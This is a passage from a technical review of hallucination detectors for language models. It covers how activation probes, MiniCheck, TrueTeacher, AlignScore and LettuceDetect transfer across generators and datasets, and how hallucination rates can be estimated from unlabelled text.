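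In the real test set for Llama 2 7B, only 27% of the pairs come from a single task, and ReDeEP's AUROC on those averages 0.55. On pairs that mix two tasks, the same arithmetic gives ReDeEP 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the rule. ReDeEP is therefore of little use to a developer who already knows which responses describe business records. The pattern is similar for Llama 2 13B, where the rule scores 0.81 and ReDeEP 0.82.

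Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether a probe could identify the task from the activations. The data-to-text prompts contain records in JSON, a structured data format. A linear probe on the last token's activations in Llama 2 7B's last layer identified those prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. The task is therefore easy to read from the activations, though this doesn't prove that any particular detector uses it as a cue.

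Losing the cue may also explain much of ReDeEP's drop on another dataset. Chen and colleagues ran it on responses from all six RAGTruth generators, where it scored 0.74 with Llama 2 7B and 0.73 with Llama 2 13B. On TRIVIA+, which contains only question answering, it scored 0.59 and 0.60. It had scored 0.64 on RAGTruth's questions alone, which is not far above its TRIVIA+ scores. Long sources probably lowered the TRIVIA+ scores further, because 14% to 22% of the responses needed too much memory and received a default score of 0.5.

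### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The Llama models answered the questions, and Llama 3 70B labelled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer.

| Model | Detector | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth | Trained or tuned on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Linear probe | 0.514 | 0.686 |
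| Llama 2 7B | Random forest | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Llama 2 7B | ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear probe | 0.504 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random forest | 0.498 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReDeEP | 0.585 | 0.585 |

All the scores in a row come from the same test data, so the linear probes' target drops are 0.17 and 0.20. The probes failed mostly because they transferred poorly, since those trained on SQuAD did moderately well. ReDeEP was no better when tuned on SQuAD, so the errors in SQuAD were hard for it to detect. Its settings can still fail to transfer between other datasets. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when tuned on Dolly, but 0.50 with the settings chosen for RAGTruth.

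The labelling rule changed along with the data. RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported spans, while the SQuAD labels record whether an answer was right. An answer can be wrong even if it names a person who appears in the passage.

Badly placed thresholds may also account for some of the near-chance scores. Many of the AUROCs reported for the probes equal the recall beside them, and some are exactly 0.5000 for a classifier that flagged every response. This suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated them from yes-or-no verdicts, which would make them balanced accuracies. A shift in a probe's scores can be enough to lower its balanced accuracy to 0.5. SAPLMA's figures don't show this pattern, yet it reached only 0.55 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth.

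Results between the three RAGTruth tasks are less informative about transfer because the linear probe performed poorly even on the task it was trained on. It averaged 0.58 on that task and 0.52 on the other two.

### Invented names in other models' text

Probes did much better in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained them to find invented names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers written without a source. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with planted errors, the same procedure caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

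A probe scores every token, and each entity gets the highest score among its tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on general questions, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much several sampled answers disagree. The probe also scored 0.87 on medical questions and 0.86 on mathematics problems, though its training data included neither. The mathematics result is more surprising because those answers contain no entities to check.

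Obeso and colleagues also compared training on long answers with training on short trivia answers, using linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored within 0.05 of those trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, and more training examples didn't close the gap. Both gaps are target drops. Short answers take far less work to label, but they seem to lack something a probe needs to learn for long ones.

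The small loss between generators mentioned earlier, typically 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, comes from a test in which the researchers trained a probe on each of five language models and applied it to text written by the other four. They always ran the text through the model the probe was trained on, so no probe was applied to another model's activations. The test shows that the signs of an invented name carry over from one model's writing to another's, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on one model's activations would work on another's.

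These probes were also more flexible than a linear probe, because Obeso and colleagues added adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to change the language model slightly and make it a better detector. They didn't report the full cross-model test for plain linear probes.

In another comparison, a probe on Mistral Small 24B's activations did about as well when trained on text by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own text, with differences of no more than 0.02. Labelled text can therefore stay useful after a developer changes models, though the probe has to be refitted.

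Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models detected hallucinations better, and that every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that a large model states correct facts that a smaller one never learned, so the smaller one can't distinguish them from inventions. If that is right, a probe will gradually become less accurate as new generators get larger than the model it reads.

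Pooling entity types could also inflate these scores. If citations are invented more often than city names, for example, a probe gets a higher AUROC just by recognising citations. Scoring each entity type separately would show how large this effect is.

### A separate model as observer

A probe can work on text that its model didn't write, so a developer can choose one model as a permanent observer. The observer processes each finished response only to produce activations for the probe. The developer can keep the same observer when the generator changes, and can use it to check text from commercial models whose activations are not public.

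O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tried this with observers from the Gemma 2 family. Their linear probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, and its score dropped very little when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A word-overlap detector fell from 0.78 on CNN/Daily Mail to 0.42 on XSum. But the probe may have learned the style of deliberate errors, because a GPT-4.1 model wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated sentences in both datasets, from the same instructions. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. On stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier one, the probe's F1 was 0.75.

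*Grounding Probes*, published in October 2026, applies the idea to natural errors. Michael Rathmayr, Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski used four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a probe for each on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth responses:

1. The observer processes the source, the question and the response.
2. At a layer near the middle, the activations are averaged over all the tokens of the response.
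3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, condenses the average to 512 numbers.
4. A linear classifier turns these into the probability that the response contains a hallucination.

Without the third step, the probe on the largest observer nearly memorised its training data. Its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training responses but 0.80 on the test responses, compared with 0.89 after condensing. A stronger penalty on large weights worked just as well, so the probe must be constrained in some way.

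Across the four observers, the probes scored 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth's full test set. Asking the observers directly whether a response was unsupported scored only 0.42 to 0.73, though this used a single untuned prompt. On individual tasks, the best probe scored 0.880 for data-to-text, 0.858 for questions and 0.838 for summaries, far above ReDeEP's scores.

Those figures still pool six generators, whose hallucination rates range from 9% of responses for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral. A rule based only on which model wrote a response would score 0.72 on the whole test set. Using each generator's hallucination rates in the full dataset, the same rule would score roughly 0.85 on data-to-text, 0.73 on questions and 0.78 on summaries. The probe's lead over this rule is therefore large on questions but much smaller on the other two tasks.

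Scoring each generator separately removes this cue but still mixes the three tasks, so the task-only rule is the right comparison. The table gives the AUROC that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated for this rule, along with the AUROC of the best probe.

| Generator | Responses hallucinated | Task-only rule | Grounding Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.035 |
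| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.062 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.727 | 0.886 | 0.159 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.130 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.809 | 0.916 | 0.107 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.106 |

The probe beats the rule on all six generators, by 0.10 on average, so it evidently detects more than the task. Its lead is smallest on GPT-4, at 0.035, which could easily be chance because only 42 of the GPT-4 responses contained hallucinations. Scoring each combination of task and generator separately would remove both cues. The paper doesn't report these scores, but anyone could calculate them from the predictions that Rathmayr and colleagues released.

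An unfamiliar generator had very little effect. Rathmayr and colleagues removed one generator at a time from the training data, kept the number of examples the same, and tested on the removed one. On average, the score hardly changed. Because all six generators in RAGTruth answered the same prompts, the researchers also ran a version in which no test prompt appeared in training. Leaving out the generator then lowered the score by 0.003 on average, and they put the upper limit of the drop at about 0.02.

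However, all six generators date from 2023, and five come from two model families. A probe trained on Llama 2 13B and 70B may do well on Llama 2 7B partly because the models are similar. Like the earlier tests between generators, this test is weak evidence about much newer models.

Changing the dataset lowered the probes' scores more than changing the generator did. On HaluEval, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue but many summaries, so an unfamiliar task can't fully explain the low scores. Nobody trained a probe on HaluEval for comparison.

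It's unclear whether detectors work less well when they read activations from a model other than the one that generated the text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to detect the first token of each hallucination in Mistral 7B's answers. Their best classifier had slightly higher average precision with activations from the much smaller SmolLM2 than with Mistral's own (0.242 against 0.221), but two simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's. The test set had only 57 such tokens, too few to show which model's activations work better.

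### Reconciling the results

Probes did well when only the generator changed. Obeso and colleagues used the same kinds of question and labelling procedure for all five models, and Rathmayr and colleagues kept RAGTruth's tasks and annotators. Going from RAGTruth to SQuAD, however, changed the task format, the source of the labels and the meaning of "hallucinated" at once. *HACK* (2025) fits this pattern, because its probes lost less than 5% between prompts that provoked errors in different ways. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks that need different ones.

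Some of the failure may come from how the probes were built. Dubanowska and colleagues used activations from only the last token. In Rathmayr and colleagues' cross-validation on RAGTruth, probes that averaged activations over the response scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher than probes that used the second-last token. Dubanowska and colleagues also fitted more than 4,000 weights for Llama 2 7B, presumably to the roughly 2,500 training responses by that model. With more weights than examples, a probe can easily learn accidental features of its training set.

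A model may have a general signal of truth even when a probe transfers poorly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every dataset. The narrow probe apparently relied on one of many features that worked on its training data.

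None of this fully explains the results on question answering. After training on RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.84 on HaluEval's questions, while Dubanowska and colleagues' probes were close to chance on SQuAD's. HaluEval's deliberately wrong answers are probably easier to detect, but the two studies also differed in the tokens, the limits on the weights and possibly the metric. Nobody has published a test of the averaged, condensed probe on SQuAD, which would show how much of the gap comes from the data.

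## Training on better and more varied data

Developers who release a detector for general use don't know what text people will check with it, so they can't collect labels for it. They can only improve the training data in advance. Some have written harder synthetic examples, some have used a stronger model to label real output, and others have pooled existing datasets. Each approach usually raises scores on the sources that supplied the new data. Far fewer experiments test for a gain on a source left out of training, which is needed to show that the detector transfers better.

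### Changing the document instead of the claim

The early corruption recipes edited the claim, so a detector could often spot an error without reading the source. *MiniCheck* keeps the claim and writes several documents for it. This claim-to-document procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
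3. GPT-4 writes a short news article containing all these sentences, which therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more articles, each without one of the sentences, so that one fact should lose its support. It then checks whether the other sentence in the pair and the remaining facts are still enough to support that fact. If they are, the program discards the article, which happened 53% of the time.
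5. The program merges the facts into shorter claims as well, and pairs each claim with each article.

One claim from Wikipedia concerned a caravan of migrants. It put more than 5,000 of them at the Tijuana Stadium and gave the stadium's capacity as 3,000. For the first fact, the article mentions that over 5,000 people from the caravan are seeking asylum and that they have camped in the stadium. For the second, it mentions that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity. Four versions of the article produce these labels:

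| Version of the article | Whole claim | "Over 5,000 are staying there" | "The capacity is 3,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| Without the doubling | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| Without the size of the caravan | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| Without the original capacity | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Two of the four articles support the claim about capacity and two don't, so a detector that ignores the article can't do better than 50% on it. Searching for "3,000" doesn't help either, because none of the articles contains that number. The detector has to find both the old capacity and the fact that it doubled.

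The design still leaves a shortcut. In this example, the whole claim is unsupported three times out of four, while the shorter claim about the 5,000 migrants is supported three times out of four. A detector that learned to label longer claims as unsupported could get 8 of the 12 labels right without using any article. Testing a trained detector on claims alone would show how much it relies on this cue.

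Articles written by GPT-4 may also differ from real sources. MiniCheck's document-to-claim procedure therefore starts with about 300 real news articles and cuts each into three chunks. GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence of at most 15 words. The procedure then deletes one sentence at a time from the chunk, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The program also pairs each summary with the other chunks of the same article, since they may support it in different words. For example, two chunks count as support for a summary that put the possible cost of delayed Hollywood films at $500 million. The summary's own chunk gave two partial losses, of about $400 million and $100 million, and another chunk gave an overall estimate of $400 million to $600 million.

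Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each procedure and found that 80% of the claim-to-document labels and 78% of the document-to-claim labels were right. A single researcher's labels were right 85% and 88% of the time, respectively.

MiniCheck's comparison with two simpler recipes suggests that the extra steps are worthwhile. In these recipes, GPT-4 either wrote a supporting document in one go and then altered it, or inserted an error directly into a summary sentence. MiniCheck trained the same network on 7,000 examples from each recipe. The version trained on edited summaries did worse than chance on held-out claim-to-document examples. Versions trained on either full procedure beat every existing detector in the comparison on the other procedure's examples. Each of these tests used a kind of data absent from training, though both kinds were synthetic.

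### Results on ten unfamiliar datasets

MiniCheck's final training set has only 35,000 examples. The two procedures supply 7,000 each, and the other 21,000 come from ANLI, a natural language inference dataset whose examples people wrote to fool a model. MiniCheck uses ANLI examples that did fool the model, and adding more ANLI data didn't help. The document-to-claim examples come last in training, so that the detector finishes on real articles. This order worked better for all three networks tested.

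MiniCheck's benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, originally combined ten human-labelled datasets, none with deliberately inserted errors. MiniCheck trained on none of these datasets, so the benchmark tests how well it transfers to new data. The closest overlap is with WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims and the pages they cite, because some of the claims used to generate MiniCheck's synthetic training data seem to come from the same collection.

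The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with the same threshold rule for every dataset. The original MiniCheck has 770 million parameters. Bespoke Labs, a training-data company, made the 7-billion-parameter version, whose scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025). The last column is from *GauntletScore* (2026), a fact-checking system that matched the best published detectors on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

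| Dataset | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4, prompted | MiniCheck 7B | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| XSum summaries | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Council meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 81.9 |
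| Reasoning steps (REVEAL) | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.6 |
| Search engine answers (ClaimVerify) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| Single facts from answers (FactCheck-GPT) | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 89.3 |
| Average of the ten | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 78.7 |

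MiniCheck scored higher than AlignScore on all ten datasets, although AlignScore had over a hundred times as many training examples. It nearly matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. The differences on CNN/Daily Mail are the least certain because only about 56 of its 558 test summaries contain an error, which gives each score a margin of roughly 6 points either way.

MiniCheck's base network differs from AlignScore's, so the team also trained AlignScore's network further on their 14,000 synthetic examples. Its average score rose from 70.4 to 72.7, which suggests the data account for about half of MiniCheck's lead.

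The team then removed parts of the training data. They also tested some versions with a separate threshold for each dataset, which they chose using labelled validation examples.

| Training data | Average, default threshold | Average, tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI examples only | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| ANLI and document-to-claim | 72.7 | – |
| ANLI and claim-to-document | 71.5 | – |
| ANLI and both | 74.7 | 75.1 |

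The synthetic data added 14.8 points at the default threshold but only 6.0 with tuned thresholds. More than half of the gain therefore came from scores that suited the default threshold better, and the rest from better separation of supported and unsupported claims. Both improvements help users who have no labels for tuning a threshold. MiniCheck's lead over AlignScore also shrinks with tuned thresholds, from 4.3 points to 2.9.

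More synthetic data didn't help on every test set. On WiCE, MiniCheck scored 74.0 when trained on claim-to-document examples alone, 75.5 on document-to-claim examples alone, and 72.2 on both. FactCheck-GPT shows the same pattern, with differences of less than 1 point. WiCE has only 358 test examples, so its 3-point drop could be chance.

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. Across all eleven, MiniCheck 7B averages 77.4 and GauntletScore averages 79.5. MiniCheck 7B, the larger MiniCheck, was trained on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. Bespoke Labs credits both its data selection and the model's size, but the selection method is proprietary, so outsiders can't separate the effect of data selection from that of size.

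GauntletScore's lead isn't clear evidence about training data either. Its engine beat each of its two component "readers" by about 2 points on average, with its largest gain on CNN/Daily Mail, but it scored 3.9 points lower than one of them on WiCE.

Scores on ExpertQA have hardly changed, with every detector in the table between 58% and 60%. The detectors may not be the main obstacle, because *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports much higher scores on its version of ExpertQA, including 78.8 for both MiniCheck and GPT-4o and 84.4 for o3-mini. A gap that large probably comes from different examples, labels or metrics.

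Training a detector on synthetic data from one field can improve it on other datasets in that field, but by less than on similar synthetic examples. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained MiniCheck 7B on synthetic financial claims and documents. Its F1 rose by 19 points on held-out examples generated the same way (67.3 to 86.4), but by only 8 points on Fin-Fact, a separate financial dataset (53.1 to 60.7).

### Labelling real output with a stronger model

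Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, collected errors that summarisation models made on their own. They trained five sizes of the language model T5 to summarise and had each one summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not. This produced 1.4 million examples without any human labelling. Experts who checked 100 of them agreed with 89% of the labels.

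Mixing good and bad summarisers supplies many errors but also creates a possible shortcut. The labels mark 14% of the largest T5's summaries as inconsistent, compared with 68% of the smallest one's. A rule based only on which model wrote each summary would have an AUROC of 0.74 on the training data, so a detector could gain a lot by recognising a weak model's style.

Gekhman and colleagues compared TrueTeacher with earlier recipes by training the same 11-billion-parameter network on ANLI plus 100,000 examples from each recipe. All the added examples used CNN/Daily Mail articles. FactEdit and Falsesum use trained models to rewrite parts of human-written summaries, while DocNLI mostly replaces words and names. The table gives average AUROC on human-labelled summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles.

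| Data added to ANLI | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| DocNLI | 0.806 | 0.820 |
| FactEdit | 0.830 | 0.740 |
| Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

Falsesum and TrueTeacher score almost the same on the familiar CNN/Daily Mail articles. On XSum, adding Falsesum to the ANLI training data made the detector much worse, while adding TrueTeacher made it slightly better. The scores in each column come from the same test data, so harder XSum errors can't explain the difference. A developer who tested only on CNN/Daily Mail would have had no reason to prefer TrueTeacher.

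But XSum wasn't entirely new to TrueTeacher. Although the experiment left out XSum's articles, TrueTeacher's five summarisers were trained on XSum, so they wrote XSum-style summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. The other recipes started from CNN/Daily Mail's own articles or summaries, so only TrueTeacher's training data included summaries in XSum's style. Training the summarisers on a third dataset would make the comparison fairer.

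Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the real summaries or the better labels mattered more. Across all the test sets, the detector trained on ANLI and Falsesum had an AUROC of 0.808. Relabelling Falsesum's examples with FLAN-PaLM raised this to 0.853. Using TrueTeacher's summaries, with enough labels flipped to match Falsesum's estimated accuracy, raised it to 0.855. Using both gave 0.864. Either change alone produced most of the benefit, so a developer with an older synthetic dataset could gain a lot just by having a strong model relabel it.

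With all 1.4 million examples, the detector scored 0.878, compared with 0.849 for its teacher, FLAN-PaLM. A student model can outperform its teacher when it specialises in one task, and this one had also been trained on many articles and summaries like those in the tests.

The best evidence that TrueTeacher's data help outside their source comes from other languages. Gekhman and colleagues trained a multilingual detector on 100,000 new examples in English, French, Spanish and German and tested it in 45 languages. Detection improved in 35 of them, at least 31 of which were absent from the new data. The average AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.772. The same number of examples in English alone raised it to 0.757, so the variety of languages also helped.

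In Tamber and colleagues' comparison, TrueTeacher did much worse on RAGTruth, which uses newer generators, than on older summaries. The real errors in TrueTeacher's training data all came from T5 models, so even the roughly 476,000 summaries labelled inconsistent may be a narrow sample.

### Joining many related tasks

AlignScore is trained on more varied data, which combine 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection, fact verification and information retrieval (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). Every example becomes a source, a claim and a label. For instance, a paraphrase pair becomes a source and a supported claim, and a question with its correct answer becomes a supported claim about the passage that contains the answer.

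Many question-answering datasets contain no wrong answers, so AlignScore used a language model to guess answers from passages with the correct answer hidden. Some guesses were right anyway, so the training data included correct claims labeled "unsupported".

More than half of AlignScore's apparent advantage over QAFactEval on the TRUE benchmark comes from datasets that also supplied its training examples. Over all 11 datasets in TRUE, AlignScore's average AUROC is 0.862 and QAFactEval's is 0.801, a lead of 0.061. Without the three datasets that AlignScore had trained on, the averages are 0.820 and 0.794, and the lead shrinks to 0.026.

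Wang and colleagues outperformed AlignScore with about a tenth of its training data. They dropped four datasets that hadn't helped, removed long passages and filtered out wrong answers that resembled the correct one. Using the same type of network as AlignScore, they trained on 452,000 cleaned examples and got an average AUROC of 0.841 on three benchmarks, against AlignScore's 0.832. When they varied the number of examples per dataset, performance peaked at a total of 452,000 for one network and 1.6 million for another, then fell. Adding examples from the same sources evidently doesn't have the same effect as adding new sources.

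The final detector, LIM-RA, also uses a stronger base network. Its AUROC was 0.869 on summaries of Shakespeare, compared with 0.723 for AlignScore, and 0.721 on legislative bills, compared with 0.616. Both subjects are unfamiliar, but GPT-3.5 inserted the errors, so the gains may not carry over to errors that occur naturally.

The last component of LIM-RA was training data meant to correct AlignScore's errors on names and numbers. AlignScore gave a claim about mountains "2,000 ft" high a score of 0.98, but only 0.02 without the comma. It also accepted "Mari Louze" as the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise. Wang and colleagues used a language model to make about 40,000 examples with altered names and numbers. These examples helped mainly with the kind of error they imitated. AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.848 on held-out examples with altered names, but the average on the three general benchmarks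 rose only from 0.860 to 0.864.

More recent detectors combine these approaches in other ways. ClearCheck trains on several tasks at once, and FactCG uses knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) to build training examples (*InFi-Check*, 2026).

### Mixing hallucination datasets

Pooling datasets made for hallucination detection, a seemingly more direct approach, has had mixed results. In a TU Wien thesis, *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications*, Verdha (2025) trained LettuceDetect on RAGBench as well as its usual dataset, RAGTruth. RAGBench contains answers to questions about customer support, finance, biomedicine, law and general knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo labelled whole sentences in RAGBench, whereas people marked the exact hallucinated spans in RAGTruth.

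The table compares detectors trained only on the dataset being tested with detectors trained on both. F1 is for whole responses, in per cent.

| Size of LettuceDetect | Training data | F1 on RAGTruth | F1 on RAGBench | AUROC on RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | tested dataset only | 76.1 | 40.7 | 0.79 |
| Base | both | 76.1 | 45.0 | 0.82 |
| Large | tested dataset only | 79.2 | 43.1 | 0.84 |
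| Large | both | 77.2 | 43.1 | 0.83 |

Only the smaller model benefited, and only on RAGBench. The larger one got worse on RAGTruth, particularly on summaries, where its F1 fell from 59.7 to 51.6. Verdha suggests that RAGBench's size and complexity introduced noise.

The threshold may explain part of the drop. Across RAGTruth, the larger model's precision rose from 80% to 86% while its recall fell from 78% to 70%, so it flagged less text. Lowering the threshold might recover some of the lost recall. GPT-4 Turbo's sentence labels and human annotators' span labels also follow different rules, and a detector trained on both has to compromise between them.

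Verdha tested the combined detectors only on the two datasets they were trained on. The larger one did slightly worse on both, but the combined detectors might still transfer better to a third dataset.

For comparison, the thesis includes scores for Luna, an earlier detector, with and without training data from the field being tested. Without that data, Luna's AUROC was slightly lower on customer support (0.74, down from 0.76), slightly higher on law (0.79, up from 0.78), and much lower on financial questions (0.64, down from 0.82). General training was therefore enough for customer support and law, but a poor substitute for examples of financial reasoning.

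Training on RAGTruth questions combined with English PsiloQA, as described earlier, also gave mixed results on sources outside the training data. It helped on biographies but not on FAVABench.

### One detector for code, tool output and documents

In *Beyond Document Grounding* (July 2026), Kovács, He and colleagues trained a detector on the widest mixture of data so far, about 145,000 examples. The mixture includes RAGTruth, all 14 languages of PsiloQA, computer code, the output of programming tools, research papers, software documentation (README files) and Wikipedia pages.

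For the five new sources, the researchers started with a correct answer and had a language model propose small replacements. A program made each replacement and recorded its position. In one example, the only wrong part of a line of code was an invented function name, `set_active_device`, so the label covers just that name. The program rejected edits that were too broad or contained giveaway words such as "incorrect". Roughly half of the attempted edits to code failed its checks. The researchers also reviewed all the code examples in the test set and kept 2,015 of 2,038.

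The table gives F1 for overlapping characters. The main detector is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and the smaller one is the 307-million-parameter mmBERT. The prompted judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Source | Type of error | Main detector | Smaller detector | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | synthetic | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | synthetic | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
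| Research papers | synthetic | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | synthetic | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia pages | synthetic | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA | elicited | 0.732 | 0.714 | – |
| RAGTruth | natural | 0.574 | 0.528 | – |

Training on code greatly improved detection on code. An earlier LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.172 on code, far below even the smaller new detector. MiniCheck 7B flagged every answer, right or wrong. A correct program fix consists largely of code that isn't in the source, so a detector has to judge whether the fix follows from the user's request and the surrounding program. Detectors trained on prose weren't trained on examples of this. The prompted judges also flagged correct answers, and a prompt written for the task helped only a little.

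These results don't show that the detector can handle a kind of source it has never seen. The test set uses new software projects, papers and articles, but every kind of source in it also appears in training. The errors in the five new sources come from the same procedure as the training errors, so the detector may have learned to recognise that procedure's edits. Retraining without code and testing on code would separate the benefit of varied training from that of having seen code.

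The main detector's lowest score is on RAGTruth, the only source with natural errors. Human annotators mark less predictable error boundaries than a program that records its own edits, which probably explains some of the gap. On whole responses, the main detector's F1 on RAGTruth was 81.8%, compared with 79.2% for the large LettuceDetect trained on RAGTruth alone. Adding the other sources evidently didn't ruin performance on RAGTruth, but the main detector's network is also larger, so the mixture may not be the reason for the improvement.

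## Adapting a detector to the setting where it will be used

A developer who knows where a detector will be used can collect data from that setting. Unlabelled text is the easiest to collect because any system in use produces it constantly. Labels are much harder to get. A developer preparing for an unknown setting has neither unlabelled text nor labels from it.

### Estimating the hallucination rate from unlabelled text

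The share of responses that a detector flags isn't the hallucination rate, because some flags are false alarms and some errors go unflagged. If π is the hallucination rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

flagged share = πr + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 13.5% of the responses in a new setting. The estimated hallucination rate is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 5%, so the share of flagged responses is nearly three times the estimated rate. The developer can then use the 5% in the prior correction described earlier.

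The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect tests, such as medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to prompted judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simulations, the estimate stayed unbiased when the labelled data and the new data had different shares of wrong answers, as long as the judge's recall and false positive rate were the same on both.

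That condition often fails in a new setting. If the new texts paraphrase more freely and the false positive rate is really 13%, the same flagged share of 13.5% implies a hallucination rate of 0.7%, compared with 11% if the false positive rate is 5%. The correct rate can't be determined from the flagged share alone.

An estimated error rate is visibly wrong when it is negative, which happens when the flagged share is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, but that zero doesn't mean there are no errors. Similarly, *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of automated transaction agents, notes that a judge that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate. Low recall also makes the estimate unstable. If a judge catches 20% of errors and flags 10% of responses, the estimated rate is 50% with no false positives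 and 33% with a false positive rate of 5%.

Even if r and f haven't changed, the developer has to estimate them from labelled examples. With 100 hallucinated and 100 clean examples, the 5% estimate above has a margin of error of about 8 points, however much unlabelled text there is. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from f, so extra labels should go to clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples, the margin falls below 3 points.

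Labelling 200 random responses from the new setting and counting the errors would also give a margin of about 3 points, without any formula. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For all seven, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. The formula is most attractive when a developer already has labels from the old setting, but that is also when r and f are most likely to be wrong.

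*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same r and f for several generators can also make comparisons between them unreliable if the judge is more accurate on one generator's text than on another's.

### Reweighting old examples and hiding the domain

Unlabelled text can also guide retraining. Importance weighting gives each old training example a weight equal to p(x) in the new setting divided by p(x) in the old one, so text that is more common in the new setting than in the old one counts for more. If 1% of the old examples and 20% of the new responses concern medicines, each old example about medicines gets a weight of 20, and each of the others gets about 0.8.

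Nobody knows these probabilities for real text. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, describes the usual way round this:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish old texts from new ones.
2. For each old text, divide the classifier's probability of "new" by its probability of "old", and multiply by the number of old texts over the number of new ones.
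3. Cap the most extreme weights, so that a few examples don't dominate.

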